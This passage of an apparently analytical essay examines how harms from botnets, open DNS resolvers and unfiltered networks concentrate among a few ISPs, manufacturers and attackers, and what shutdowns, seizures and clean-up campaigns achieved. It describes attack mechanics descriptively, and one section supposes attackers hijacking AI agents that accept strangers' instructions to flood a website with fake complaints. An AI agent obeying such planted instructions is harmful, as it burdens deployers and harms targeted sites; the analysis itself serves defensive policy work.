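Van Eeten and colleagues limit their conclusion to infected machines. They say many other kinds of crime do thrive on weakest-link problems among providers, and cite "bulletproof" hosting, in which a company rents servers to criminals and ignores complaints about them.

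The difference comes from how many machines an attacker needs. A flood of traffic may take hundreds of thousands of infected devices, and the harm adds up across them, so cleaning each device weakens the flood a little. But the same botnet needs only a small number of servers to command those devices. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 64,000 attack commands to a botnet's devices, issued by 484 servers. They traced the botnet's start to a single address at a US hosting company that they describe as bulletproof. A search for vulnerable devices ran from that address for about two hours, and the botnet appeared some 40 minutes after the search ended.

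If 999 out of 1,000 hosting companies refuse criminal customers, a botnet's operator can rent servers from the one that doesn't. The other companies' care then achieves little, as the minimum rule predicts. So a single botnet can be a total-effort problem in its infected devices and a weakest-link problem in the servers that control them.

Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, describes a hosting company that tolerated abuse for many years by failing to enforce its own rules. Its largest customer was at one point a known spammer. Other networks eventually blocked the company's entire network, many customers left, and police seized some of its customers' servers.

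However, identifying such companies from abuse counts is risky for the same reason that ranking ISPs is. Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers*, criticize researchers who call a host bad or bulletproof because abuse concentrates there. Existing measures usually just count incidents or, at most, divide the count by the size of the provider's address space. A host is bulletproof because of how it responds to complaints, which a count of incidents doesn't reveal.

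### Mirai and factory passwords

The infected machines in the spam study were mostly computers, whose owners could have installed updates or avoided pirated software. Owners have much less control over household devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers, which have supplied the largest botnets since 2016.

Mirai, the botnet that Antonakakis and colleagues studied, spread by guessing passwords. An infected device searched random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings for particular products. If a pair worked, it sent the new device's address to the attacker's server. Another program then logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device began searching too.

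Mirai used a crude method but spread quickly. In the first minute, 834 devices were searching for others to infect, and within 20 hours Mirai had infected nearly 65,000. It settled at 200,000 to 300,000 infections in September 2016, then peaked at 600,000 in late November after a new version exploited a flaw in home routers. Most of the devices searched at less than 250 bytes per second, but together they sent over 600 gigabits per second at KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, in one of the largest attacks recorded by then.

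Infections were as concentrated as the spam sources. On the day of that attack, 10 networks contained 44.3% of the devices infected with Mirai, and 100 networks contained 78.6%. Only 3 of those 10 were among the 100 largest networks in the world, so network size does not explain the concentration well.

Antonakakis and colleagues also provide a rough way to adjust for each country's size. Before Mirai appeared, a scan of the internet counted the devices in each country that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and insecure system that Mirai used. If all these devices had been equally vulnerable, each country's share of infections would have matched its share of devices. The last column below divides the share of infections by the share of devices.

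| Country | Share of devices accepting Telnet logins, July 2016 | Share of Mirai infections, September 2016 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.2 |
| Vietnam | 1.8% | 12.5% | 6.9 |
| Brazil | 7.9% | 15.0% | 1.9 |
| South Korea | 7.9% | 6.0% | 0.8 |
| China | 22.5% | 6.5% | 0.3 |

A Telnet device in Colombia was almost 30 times as likely to be infected as one in China. Colombian owners were probably not 30 times as careless. One ISP, Telefónica Colombia, had 11.9% of the world's Mirai infections, about 85% of the Colombian total. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the regional pattern reflects where each manufacturer sold its products. An ISP that supplied many of its customers with the same vulnerable router would also produce a cluster like Colombia's.

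Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type or maker of a device from only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Most of the devices they identified were cameras, video recorders and routers, and the most common makers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. They conclude that the market shares and design decisions of a few manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected.

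### Infections traced to a few manufacturers

In *Superspreaders*, Rodríguez, Noroozian and colleagues (2021) set out to identify those manufacturers for the Dutch government, which wanted to know what companies to approach first. From July to September 2020 they monitored a block of unused internet addresses. Mirai's search traffic carries a distinctive mark, so any address that sent marked traffic to the block almost certainly had an infected device behind it. The researchers immediately connected back to the address and recorded any login page or greeting the device displayed. They limited the analysis to consumer ISPs in 68 countries and labelled the responses by hand.

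The researchers identified 31,950 infected devices from 70 manufacturers. Nine manufacturers accounted for around 42% of all infections (the paper's abstract rounds this to almost 50%), and the other 61 accounted for about 9%. The researchers could not identify the maker of the remaining devices. Among devices with a known maker, Hikvision had 28% and Avtech had 25%. The same manufacturers recurred around the world. Infected Hikvision devices, for example, appeared in 54 of the 68 countries.

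The unidentified half of the devices could change this result. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that it probably doesn't include another major manufacturer, because a major manufacturer's devices are unlikely to give rare responses. But a handful of generic responses seem to account for most of the unidentified devices, and those devices could come from one large manufacturer or dozens of small ones.

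As with ISPs, a manufacturer may top the list because it sells many devices. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Considered*, analyzed scans of 83 million devices in 16 million homes and found that 100 of some 14,000 manufacturers had made 90% of the devices, a finding that Rodríguez and colleagues cite. A few companies would therefore have made most of the infected devices even if every manufacturer were equally careless. *Superspreaders* gives each company's share of infections but not its share of sales, so it can't show whether a Hikvision camera was more likely to be infected than a competitor's.

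The study has some information on how careful the manufacturers were. Of the 70 manufacturers, 53% offered software updates on their websites, 43% explained how to change the password and 26% gave advice on protecting the device. A third did none of these.

The manufacturers with the most infections offered more of this kind of support than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it prevented infections. Among the 20 with the most infections, 65% offered updates, 60% explained how to change the password and 40% gave security advice. Hikvision and Avtech both offered updates. The likely reason is that bigger companies have both more customers and better websites. Rodríguez and colleagues did not check whether the updates fixed the relevant flaws, and they found that the support pages were often hard to find and follow.

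The manufacturers' more serious failure came earlier, when they designed the products. Almost 80% of the infected devices of known type were video recorders and cameras, and most of these had weak built-in passwords, according to their manuals. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that giving each device its own password would help prevent most of the infections. The manufacturer is what Varian calls the least-cost avoider, because it can make that change once for every customer. Otherwise, millions of owners would have to find a support page, understand it and act on it.

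Kumar and colleagues found that security varied by region even among devices from the same company, so manufacturers are not the only influence. Rodríguez and colleagues found about 150 infected devices per 100,000 broadband subscribers in Taiwan and 91 in Vietnam, but only 2 in the United States and 2 in China. These figures depend on which products people in each country buy, and probably also on how ISPs set up their networks, so they would be weak evidence of how careful people in each country are.

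### The record botnets of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent botnets still rely on household devices. Aisuru became a major threat in 2025, and Kimwolf followed within months. FastNetMon's *Aisuru botnet sets a new DDoS record at 31.4 Tbps* (2026) describes them as closely related but distinct, possibly with some of the same people behind them.

Estimates of the size of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets vary widely. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the network operator Arelion put Aisuru at more than 500,000 devices and Kimwolf at more than 2 million by early 2026. Akamai, a company that protects websites from attacks, estimated 1 million to 4 million devices for the two together. In March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities shut down the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the four had infected more than 3 million devices.

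Their attacks were far larger than Mirai's. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes an attack on 31 October 2025 that peaked at 29.7 terabits per second. In December an attack reached 31.4 terabits per second, the largest publicly disclosed up to then and roughly 50 times the volume that Mirai had aimed at Krebs's site in 2016. Aisuru's operators allegedly issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf's more than 25,000, according to court documents cited by Akamai.

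The number of devices doesn't fully explain this growth. Even if all 4 million devices in Akamai's highest estimate had taken part in the December attack, each would have sent about 8 megabits per second on average. The same calculation for Mirai in September 2016 gives 2 to 3 megabits per second. Aisuru also included rented cloud servers, which usually have much faster connections than home cameras.

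Connection speed may help explain where the attacks came from. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru was drawing most of its attack capacity from devices on US ISPs. According to SC Media's summary, the evidence came from Steven Ferguson, a security engineer whose company Aisuru had attacked. Nearly a dozen of the 20 biggest traffic sources were US ISPs, led by AT&T, followed by Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. Ferguson had seen 500 gigabits of attack traffic come through Comcast alone, not far short of Mirai's whole attack on Krebs.

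Five years earlier, the United States had one of the lowest infection rates in the study by Rodríguez and colleagues. American ISPs may have become more careless since then, or their customers may have bought more vulnerable devices. But countries with many customers and fast connections also rank higher when the measure is traffic. An infected camera on a fast line can do several times as much damage as the same camera on a slow one, even if its owner and manufacturer were no more careless. Ferguson's figures also came from one defender's logs, so they don't show how the traffic from all of Aisuru's attacks was distributed.

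ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, relays a finding by the security company Netscout that Aisuru could not forge the sender's address on its traffic. The ISPs could therefore trace attacks back to the homes of customers with infected devices. Whether the ISPs acted on this would be better evidence of their care than the amount of traffic they carried.

By January 2026, Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Most were unofficial Android TV boxes, which people buy to stream video. The infections were therefore concentrated in one type of product, as Mirai's had been in cameras and recorders. A government can ask Hikvision for better passwords, but it may struggle to find anyone responsible for an unofficial TV box.

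Attack traffic is also only part of the harm. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices to services that help criminals hide where their traffic comes from. Companies that collect website data in bulk, including for AI projects, used such services to look like ordinary home users. These visits through infected devices harm the websites, but a ranking of DDoS sources would leave out those losses.

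Large botnets and frequent attacks continued after the March shutdown. In September, Woollacott (2026) reported in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that police action had had an effect, but that "super-botnets" and hijacked cloud servers had made attacks more intense. Cloudflare (2026) counted more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of the year and found that attacks were becoming shorter and more frequent. A single botnet can launch thousands of attacks, so we can't tell from these counts whether the sources became more or less concentrated.

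### How far infected machines support the first two claims

A small share of ISPs accounts for most of the harm done by infected machines, and a small share of manufacturers probably does too. A small share of individual machines also does most of the harm, almost by definition, because only infected machines take orders from a botnet and perhaps 5% of machines were infected in the late 2000s. But 5% of the world's computers was many millions of machines, each of which did very little of the damage, and no small group of owners stood out.

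The evidence that carelessness makes the biggest sources stand out is weaker. Large ISPs topped the spam rankings mainly because they were large, and they did slightly better per customer than small ones. Carelessness probably explains some of the hundredfold difference between ISPs of similar size, but nobody has measured how much.

The case against some manufacturers is stronger, since they chose the weak built-in passwords that Mirai later used to get in. Even so, infections per device sold would be needed to tell whether Hikvision was more careless than its competitors or just sold more cameras.

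Device owners are the closest equivalent to the deployers of AI agents, and the evidence for blaming them is the weakest. Mirai searched the internet at random, so whether a camera was infected probably depended more on its model than on how careful its owner was.

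## Open resolvers and forged traffic

Attackers can also use other people's machines without infecting them. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends requests to ordinary servers but writes the victim's address in the sender field. The servers then flood the victim with their replies.

The attack works best with servers that send long replies to short requests. Attackers often use resolvers, which look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com in the Domain Name System (DNS). Most resolvers should serve only one company's staff or one ISP's customers, but an open resolver answers anyone. A lookup usually takes one message in each direction, with no earlier exchange to confirm who is asking, so the resolver can't detect the forgery.

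The amplification factor is the size of the reply divided by the size of the request. *Forward to Hell?* (Koch, Dolzmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 40 to 60 for DNS lookups that produce long replies. At a factor of 40, an attacker who sends 1 gigabit per second of forged requests can direct 40 gigabits per second at the victim. The attacker also stays hidden, because the victim sees only the servers' addresses.

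### Who makes these attacks possible

Most owners of open servers are careless rather than malicious. According to Koch and colleagues, most of the servers are open by accident, and most of the network operators they spoke to had never heard of one common type of open server. Some servers, such as Google's public resolver, are open on purpose, and their operators limit how many requests the servers answer. About 1.4 million servers were open in early 2026.

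Network operators who let out packets with forged addresses are careless too. An ISP or hosting company can check whether the sender's address on each outgoing packet belongs to its own network, and drop the packet if it doesn't. Engineers call this source address validation, or filtering for short. In recent tests, about a fifth of networks failed to filter in at least one place. If that share holds for the whole internet, more than 10,000 networks have gaps.

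The people who run attack services are malicious. Their websites, known as booters, let customers with little technical skill order attacks through subscriptions that start at a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 48 largest booters, whose domains the FBI seized in December 2022, made up half of those then operating, which implies a total of about 100. Earlier studies found that booters carry out hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, many of them by reflection. Booters have far more customers than operators, and Cloudflare (2026) mentions a police operation in 2026 that targeted more than 75,000 users.

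A few attackers may account for most DNS reflection attacks. Nawrocki, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *The Far Side of DNS Amplification*, studied three months of traffic at a European exchange point, where more than a hundred networks connect. They attributed 59% of the DNS reflection attacks they found there to a single person or group, whose requests had a recognizable pattern. However, the same pattern appeared in at most 0.6% of the attacks that decoy servers recorded, so the 59% may not hold for the internet as a whole.

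A list of attack sources by address would show thousands of careless server owners and none of these attackers.

### Open servers since 2013

The number of open servers has fallen sharply. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2016) cites a count of 32 million in October 2013. *On misusing transparent DNS forwarders For amplification attacks* (2026), on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, gives more than 25 million for 2014 and 1.4 million for 2026. Nawrocki and colleagues cite 2.1 million for 2021, and Koch and colleagues cite 1.7 million for 2024. These counts come from different projects, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a fall of about 94% since 2014.

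Transparent forwarders are one type of open server that has hardly declined in number. They are typically misconfigured routers that pass a request on to a resolver without changing the sender's address, so the resolver replies directly to the victim. APNIC reports about 530,000 of these devices, 31% in Brazil and 24% in India. The researchers could identify the maker of only 2.5% of the devices, but 76% of those were MikroTik routers. As with Mirai, the harm may depend more on the product than on who owns it.

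About three-quarters of transparent forwarders send their requests to resolvers run by Google or Cloudflare, so two well-run companies answer requests for some 400,000 careless owners. Other open servers also depend on one another. Li, Yan and Li (2025) found that 1.9 million open servers formed only 81,636 connected groups. A few companies may therefore be able to restrict many open servers without contacting each owner.

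### Networks that let forged addresses out

Filtering is harder to measure because the test has to run from inside the network. Since 2005, the Spoofer project has asked volunteers to run a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the network isn't filtering them.

Luckie, Beverly and colleagues analyzed the results up to August 2019 in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*. In the final year, 25.2% of networks tested over IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, let forged packets out from at least one block of addresses. CAIDA, the research center that runs the project, publishes the latest figures on its *State of IP Spoofing* page. In the year to November 2026, 579 of 2,686 networks (22%) let forged packets out.

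The longest comparison leaves out tests from behind routers that rewrite addresses, as most home routers do.

| Share that let forged packets out | May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Year to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Address blocks | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |

A network counts as failing if any of its tested blocks fails, so more thorough testing can raise the figure in the first row without any change in filtering. The second row doesn't have this problem, and it improved only slightly in 20 years. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found a rising trend in networks that carry packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

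The true share of networks with gaps may be higher, because operators who don't filter, or don't know about the problem, are less likely to volunteer for the test (*Source Address Validation*, 2023). *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) combined the volunteers' results with tests run from outside the network, and found gaps at 250 of 334 ISPs. But these were large companies with many address blocks, so each had many chances to fail.

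### Who pays for filtering and who benefits

Filtering takes staff time because engineers have to keep the list of valid addresses up to date. CAIDA's *Spoofer* page explains that a mistake in the filter can also block genuine customers. The filter protects strangers from attacks that begin inside the network, but it doesn't protect the network from attacks that begin elsewhere, so the network's own benefit, *v*ᵢ in Varian's model, is close to zero.

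Filtering doesn't help a network's reputation much either, because, as Lone and colleagues point out, customers and other networks usually can't see whether it filters. A victim can't easily trace a forged packet back to the network that let it out, so it's hard to hold that network liable.

Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Networks can also filter *incoming* packets whose source addresses are forged to look internal, which protects the network that does the filtering. Incentives alone would therefore make incoming filters more common than outgoing ones, but Luckie and colleagues found that they were less common, with gaps in incoming filtering at 67% of tested IPv4 networks. Many operators are probably unaware of both problems or haven't got around to fixing them.

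Incentives seem to matter more once operators know about a gap. The Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed a test. The emails had no measurable effect on outgoing filtering, but when they stopped, repairs to incoming filtering dropped to one a month. Public lists worked better. After the project began sending lists of failing networks to operators' mailing lists, repairs to outgoing filtering doubled to about 21 a month. Even so, the project found repairs in only 352 address blocks and no sign of repair in 4,480.

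Public promises were less effective. Luckie and colleagues studied members of MANRS, an industry initiative, most of whom had committed to filtering. In tests probably run by the member's own staff, 11% of member networks let forged packets out. The figure rose to 25% in tests probably run by visitors, about the same as for other networks.

CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) lists a North American network that first failed the spoofing test in September 2016 and was still failing nine years later. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed.

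Carelessness explains part of the difference in filtering between networks. Lone and colleagues found that ISPs that made more effort on other security measures also filtered more, while revenue and subscription prices had no significant effect. Larger ISPs left a higher proportion of their addresses unfiltered, perhaps because complex networks are harder to filter. But Luckie and colleagues report that even networks as large as Comcast's and AT&T's are filtered throughout. They argue that the only likely way to get the remaining networks to filter is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. This would make the equipment maker the least-cost avoider, as the camera manufacturer was with factory passwords.

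### When closing 95% of servers changes nothing

Suppose an attacker wants to send 500 Gbit/s to a victim, and each open server can supply 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The attacker needs 100,000 servers. If 2 million are open, that is 20 times as many as the attack requires.

| Share of open servers closed | Servers left | Size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000,000 | 500 Gbit/s |
| 90% | 200,000 | 500 Gbit/s |
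| 95% | 100,000 | 500 Gbit/s |
| 97% | 60,000 | 300 Gbit/s |
| 99% | 20,000 | 100 Gbit/s |
| 99.9% | 2,000 | 10 Gbit/s |

The first 1.9 million owners to close their servers do not reduce this attack at all. Anyone who evaluated the clean-up at that point would conclude it had failed, even though every further closure would reduce the attack.

Below 100,000 servers, the size of the attack depends entirely on how many careless owners remain. If 99% of the servers are closed and another 20,000 owners then become careless, the attack doubles to 200 Gbit/s, even though 98% of owners are still careful. The problem resembles the weakest-target model while servers are plentiful, because the attacker uses whichever servers are left, but it resembles total effort once they are scarce.

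Real attackers usually use only a small fraction of the servers available to them. In *Glossy Mirrors*, Yazdani, Resing and Sperotto studied 555,881 DNS reflection attacks from 2023 and found that the vast majority involved fewer than 200 servers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of ways to detect reflection attacks, cites research in which attacks bought from booters used 346 servers on average. The largest attacks whose servers Yazdani and colleagues could count in full used about 94,000 open resolvers, or 5.9% of those available.

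Even after a 94% fall in the number of open servers, attackers therefore still have far more than they normally use. Many of the remaining servers change address often, which makes them inconvenient for attackers, but Koch and colleagues cite an estimate that 20,000 to 30,000 keep the same address. Cloudflare reported that DNS reflection attacks rose by 215% in the third quarter of 2026, though they made up only 3.43% of the network-level attacks it counted.

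Closing the worst servers first would help, but perhaps not enough. Yazdani (2022), in *Open DNS resolvers, from bad to worse*, estimated that fixing the most powerful 20% of open resolvers would remove 80% of their combined attack potential. In the example, that would cut total capacity from 10,000 Gbit/s to 2,000 Gbit/s, still four times what the attacker wants. Removing the few sources with most of the capacity for harm can therefore leave a particular attack unchanged.

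### What else limits an attack

The example assumes that the attacker can send as many forged requests as the servers can answer. If *F* is the amount of forged traffic, *a* the amplification factor, *n* the number of servers and *s* the amount each can supply, the size of the attack is

min(*aF*, *ns*)

If servers amplify traffic by a factor of 40, an attack of 500 Gbit/s needs 12.5 Gbit/s of forged requests. An attacker who can send only 1 Gbit/s can produce an attack of at most 40 Gbit/s, which takes 8,000 servers. Closing 99% of the 2 million servers would not reduce this attack, because 20,000 would remain. Halving the forged traffic the attacker can send would reduce it to 20 Gbit/s.

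Reducing that supply is difficult, however, because the attacker may need only one network that doesn't filter. Lone and colleagues call filtering a weakest-link problem because even a handful of such networks keeps the attack possible. In the study by Nawrocki and colleagues, for example, 99.8% of the dominant attacker's requests at one stage entered the exchange point through a single network, and the attacker appears to have moved its equipment twice within a year.

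The minimum rule is only an approximation. A small network may not have enough capacity for a large attack, and if only a few unfiltered networks were left, others could find them and cut them off more easily. But while thousands of networks remain unfiltered, adding filtering to one makes little difference to an attacker who can switch to another.

Servers also vary in how much traffic they can send. In a laboratory test that APNIC describes, a small MikroTik router acting as an ordinary forwarder delivered about 50 Mbit/s to the victim before it ran out of processing power. At that rate, 10,000 servers would be enough for the attack in the example, and more would be needed if they were slower. Yazdani and colleagues found that the size of real attacks did not rise in proportion to the number of servers they used.

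The damage depends on the victim. According to Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026, 100 Mbit/s is enough to overwhelm a server or website, and 100 Gbit/s can knock most unprotected data centers offline. Closing 99% of the servers in the example would not save most of those data centers. Only 20 servers sending 5 Mbit/s each could overwhelm a small website, so protecting it through closures alone would mean closing all but a handful of the 1.4 million servers open today. Cloudflare has 500,000 Gbit/s of capacity and could easily absorb the full 500 Gbit/s.

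Attackers can also switch to other kinds of server. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) cites a 2019 count of about 9 million potentially usable time servers, five years after a major clean-up. The booters it tested used only 868 servers in total. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare saw attacks through one type of office directory server almost disappear while DNS reflection grew. A count of open resolvers therefore covers only some of the servers that attackers can use to reflect traffic.

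### Which agent harms could work this way

An attacker could use badly secured agents in much the same way. Suppose someone needs 1,000 agents to flood a website with fake complaints. If 20,000 agents accept instructions from strangers, securing 90% of them still leaves 2,000, twice as many as the attack needs. The agents also provide a kind of amplification, because a one-sentence instruction can set off hours of work. The deployer pays for that work, and the complaints reach the website from the deployer's agent instead of the attacker.

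Attackers may run short of agents sooner than of resolvers. Running an agent costs money, so a deployer may notice an unexpected bill, and a spending limit caps how much each agent can contribute to an attack. A model company could also block the same abuse across many deployers at once.

The comparison works only if the attacker can use one agent in place of another. An attacker who wants a particular hospital's records needs an agent with access to them, and thousands of badly secured agents elsewhere won't help. A scammer who runs their own agents doesn't need anyone else's, so better security by other deployers won't stop them.

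The shopkeeper's price-checking agent doesn't fit either, because no attacker is looking for a replacement. The competitor's server can still have its own threshold, coping with 100 such agents but failing under 200. Then any deployer who reduces their agent's traffic helps keep the server running, even one who was already fairly careful.

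## What happened when the worst sources were removed or repaired

Acting against the worst sources helps outsiders only if the harm doesn't come back from somewhere else. Since 2008, companies, police forces and researchers have acted against sources of spam and paid attacks, and against badly configured servers, and in several cases someone measured the results. They disconnected companies, seized websites, or persuaded or forced the owners of vulnerable machines to fix them.

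### The McColo shutdown

In 2008 a Californian hosting company called McColo housed the servers that controlled six major botnets. *Spam levels recover* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to those botnets. Complaints about the company had achieved nothing (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Its two internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut it off on 11 November after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation.

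Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009) puts the drop at 70%, and Spamhaus saw about 60%, but other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from mail systems that counted only the spam that got past a blocklist. Clayton's data from a British ISP fit this explanation, because the spam that blocklists caught there fell by more than total spam did. The number of emails the ISP rejected because the address didn't exist also fell, from up to 900,000 a day to about 50,000.

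A before-and-after comparison is usually weak evidence of cause, but McColo provided an accidental second test. The company got back online for a few hours through another network, Telia, and Spamhaus saw McColo's bots sending spam again. Telia then cut the connection.

The botnets needed only new control servers, since the computers were still infected. Spam began to rise after two weeks. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) reported that two large botnets, Rustock and Srizbi, had revived by the end of November. One security company then put spam at two-thirds of its old level, and another put it below half. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the full recovery to the second half of March 2009. If spam stayed 70% below its old level for two weeks and then recovered steadily over the next 16, a decision by only two companies prevented about seven weeks' worth of spam.

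Later shutdowns had less effect. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered less than a month after the shutdown of the provider 3FN and two days after that of Real Host, another provider. Spammers may have relied less on these providers than on McColo, but Google had also seen signs that they were building sturdier botnets to survive another shutdown like McColo's.

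Defenders then went after the botnets' control servers directly. They crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and disrupted Waledac, Mariposa and Zeus. Spam fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2009 and the first quarter of 2010. Google, which sold spam filtering, concluded that spammers bought, rented or built another botnet when they lost one. The weakest-target model predicts this displacement.

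### Blocking the mail port

ISPs have also tried to stop spam at the infected computer. Mail servers pass messages to one another through a numbered channel called port 25. Home users rarely need it, because they send email through their ISP's server, but a spam bot uses it to reach the recipient's mail server directly. An ISP can therefore block port 25 for home customers without disrupting much legitimate email.

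Van Eeten and colleagues found that, in various cases, spam from an ISP fell briefly after the ISP blocked the port, then returned to its old volume within about a month. The bots had switched to sending spam through the ISP's own mail server, in amounts too small to trigger its limits.

This observation came from spam-trap data, not a controlled comparison, and blocking may have worked better at other ISPs. Where spam returned, the attacker hadn't needed new machines. The block may also have left the ISP worse off, because networks that block its mail server for sending spam also block its customers' ordinary email.

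### Seizing attack services

Police have acted repeatedly against booters, the websites that sell DDoS attacks. These operations have no good control group, because a booter's customers and victims can be anywhere. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) instead used the trend and the seasons to model how many reflection attacks decoy servers should have recorded each week from June 2016 to April 2019. It found five periods when the real number fell well below the model's estimate, and each matched a widely reported event. Vu and colleagues later used similar methods to study two rounds of seizures in 2022 and 2023.

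| Event | Fall in weekly attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences Mirai's creators, September and October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
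| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear change | |

Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make this less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but did not fall significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

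The longest effect followed the closure of a marketplace. After a phone call with an FBI agent, the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, shut the section where booters advertised. A replacement forum appeared a few months later but attracted only about 800 members. The closure may not explain the whole effect, however, because police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, a major booter, seven weeks earlier.

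The December 2018 operation closed two of the three biggest booters. As the market recovered, the third came to hold about 60% of it. The operation's lasting effect was probably smaller than the number of reflection attacks suggests. From March 2019, booters' own attack counters kept rising while reflection attacks leveled off. Collier and colleagues believe booters were moving to botnets, whose attacks the decoy servers couldn't detect.

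By 2022, booter operators could often recover quickly from a seizure. Of the 48 booters that police seized that December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that police seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. To return, most operators bought a similar domain name and announced it on Telegram.

The returning websites got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks still recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers found new booters or other ways to attack. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds. Even the temporary fall may be partly seasonal, because two of the study's four datasets show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation.

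In a separate campaign, the UK's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand for booters. From December 2017 to June 2018, it bought search advertisements warning people in the UK who looked for these services that attacks are illegal. This campaign did have a comparison group, because people in the United States didn't see the advertisements. Attacks on UK addresses stopped growing, while growth in the United States sped up.

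Vu and colleagues report that the advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, but their benefit disappeared soon after they ended. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements mainly discouraged new customers, many of whom had assumed that booters were legal. Even in a criminal market, a warning can deter someone who hasn't thought about the harm.

### Cutting off payment

Spammers and booters need a way to collect money, and there are far fewer payment companies than infected computers. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues made more than 100 purchases from websites advertised in spam. A few banks processed payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. A spammer can replace a domain name in minutes, but a new merchant account requires a bank's approval. The banks therefore looked like a promising place to intervene, but the study didn't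 test what would happen if they stopped serving spammers.

PayPal tried something similar when it closed accounts linked to booters. Collier and colleagues cite research on one booter, vDOS, which found that only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably remained profitable until the arrests of 2016.

This is good evidence that losing a convenient payment method hurts a seller. It is weaker evidence that there were fewer attacks, because the customers who left may have bought from another booter. PayPal's action also led booters to shift to cryptocurrency, where no single company can close their accounts, so the same action would be less useful in future.

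### The time-server clean-up

Time servers keep other computers' clocks accurate. Many used to have a feature called monlist, which listed up to 600 computers that had recently contacted the server. Attackers used it for reflection attacks because the reply could be up to 4,670 times as large as the request, far more than with DNS lookups. Owners could turn the feature off without affecting the clock service.

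Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues, in *Exit from Hell?* (2014), scanned the internet every week from November 2013 to February 2014 and helped run a campaign against monlist. They worked with security organizations and Cisco, whose routers accounted for many of the vulnerable machines, on public instructions for fixing the problem. They also gave lists of vulnerable addresses to contacts at hundreds of large ISPs and national computer emergency teams.

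The number of servers with monlist turned on fell 92.4%, from 1.65 million in mid-December to 126,000 in late February. By June it had fallen to about 87,000. A second scanner on another network confirmed that the drop was real and not a result of networks blocking the first scanner.

The campaign had a rough comparison group in the millions of other time servers that had only a milder flaw. The same change of settings would fix this flaw, and the public instructions applied to these servers too, but Kührer and colleagues did not send anyone the servers' addresses. The number of servers with only the milder flaw fell by just about 18%. Including servers that also had monlist, the fall was 33.9%.

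The direct notices probably explain much of the difference, but not necessarily all. Owners had more reason to fix the dangerous feature, which also got more publicity, including from a record attack in February. The campaigners often released instructions and address lists in the same week, so Kührer and colleagues could not tell which had worked. After talking to ISPs, they had the impression that repeated personal contact mattered and that public advisories alone may go unread.

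A few organizations accounted for much of the reduction. In 73 networks, the number of vulnerable servers fell from more than 100 to zero within a week. The network operators had probably blocked the traffic themselves, since so many owners are unlikely to have acted at once. Of the 96 networks with at least 1,000 vulnerable servers, about half eliminated more than 95% of them, but nine left more than half in place. In the United States, where the researchers had good contacts, 2.6% of the servers remained vulnerable, compared with 47.9% in Taiwan, where they had fewer.

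Over the same 13 weeks, the number of open resolvers stayed between 23 million and 25.5 million. No one was running a comparable campaign to fix them at the time, and they would have been harder to fix. After one week, 94% of time servers still had the same address, compared with 47% of open resolvers, many of which were probably on home connections. About half of a list of open resolvers is therefore out of date within a week, which gives an ISP little time to act on it. The number of open resolvers did eventually fall, but that took more than a decade.

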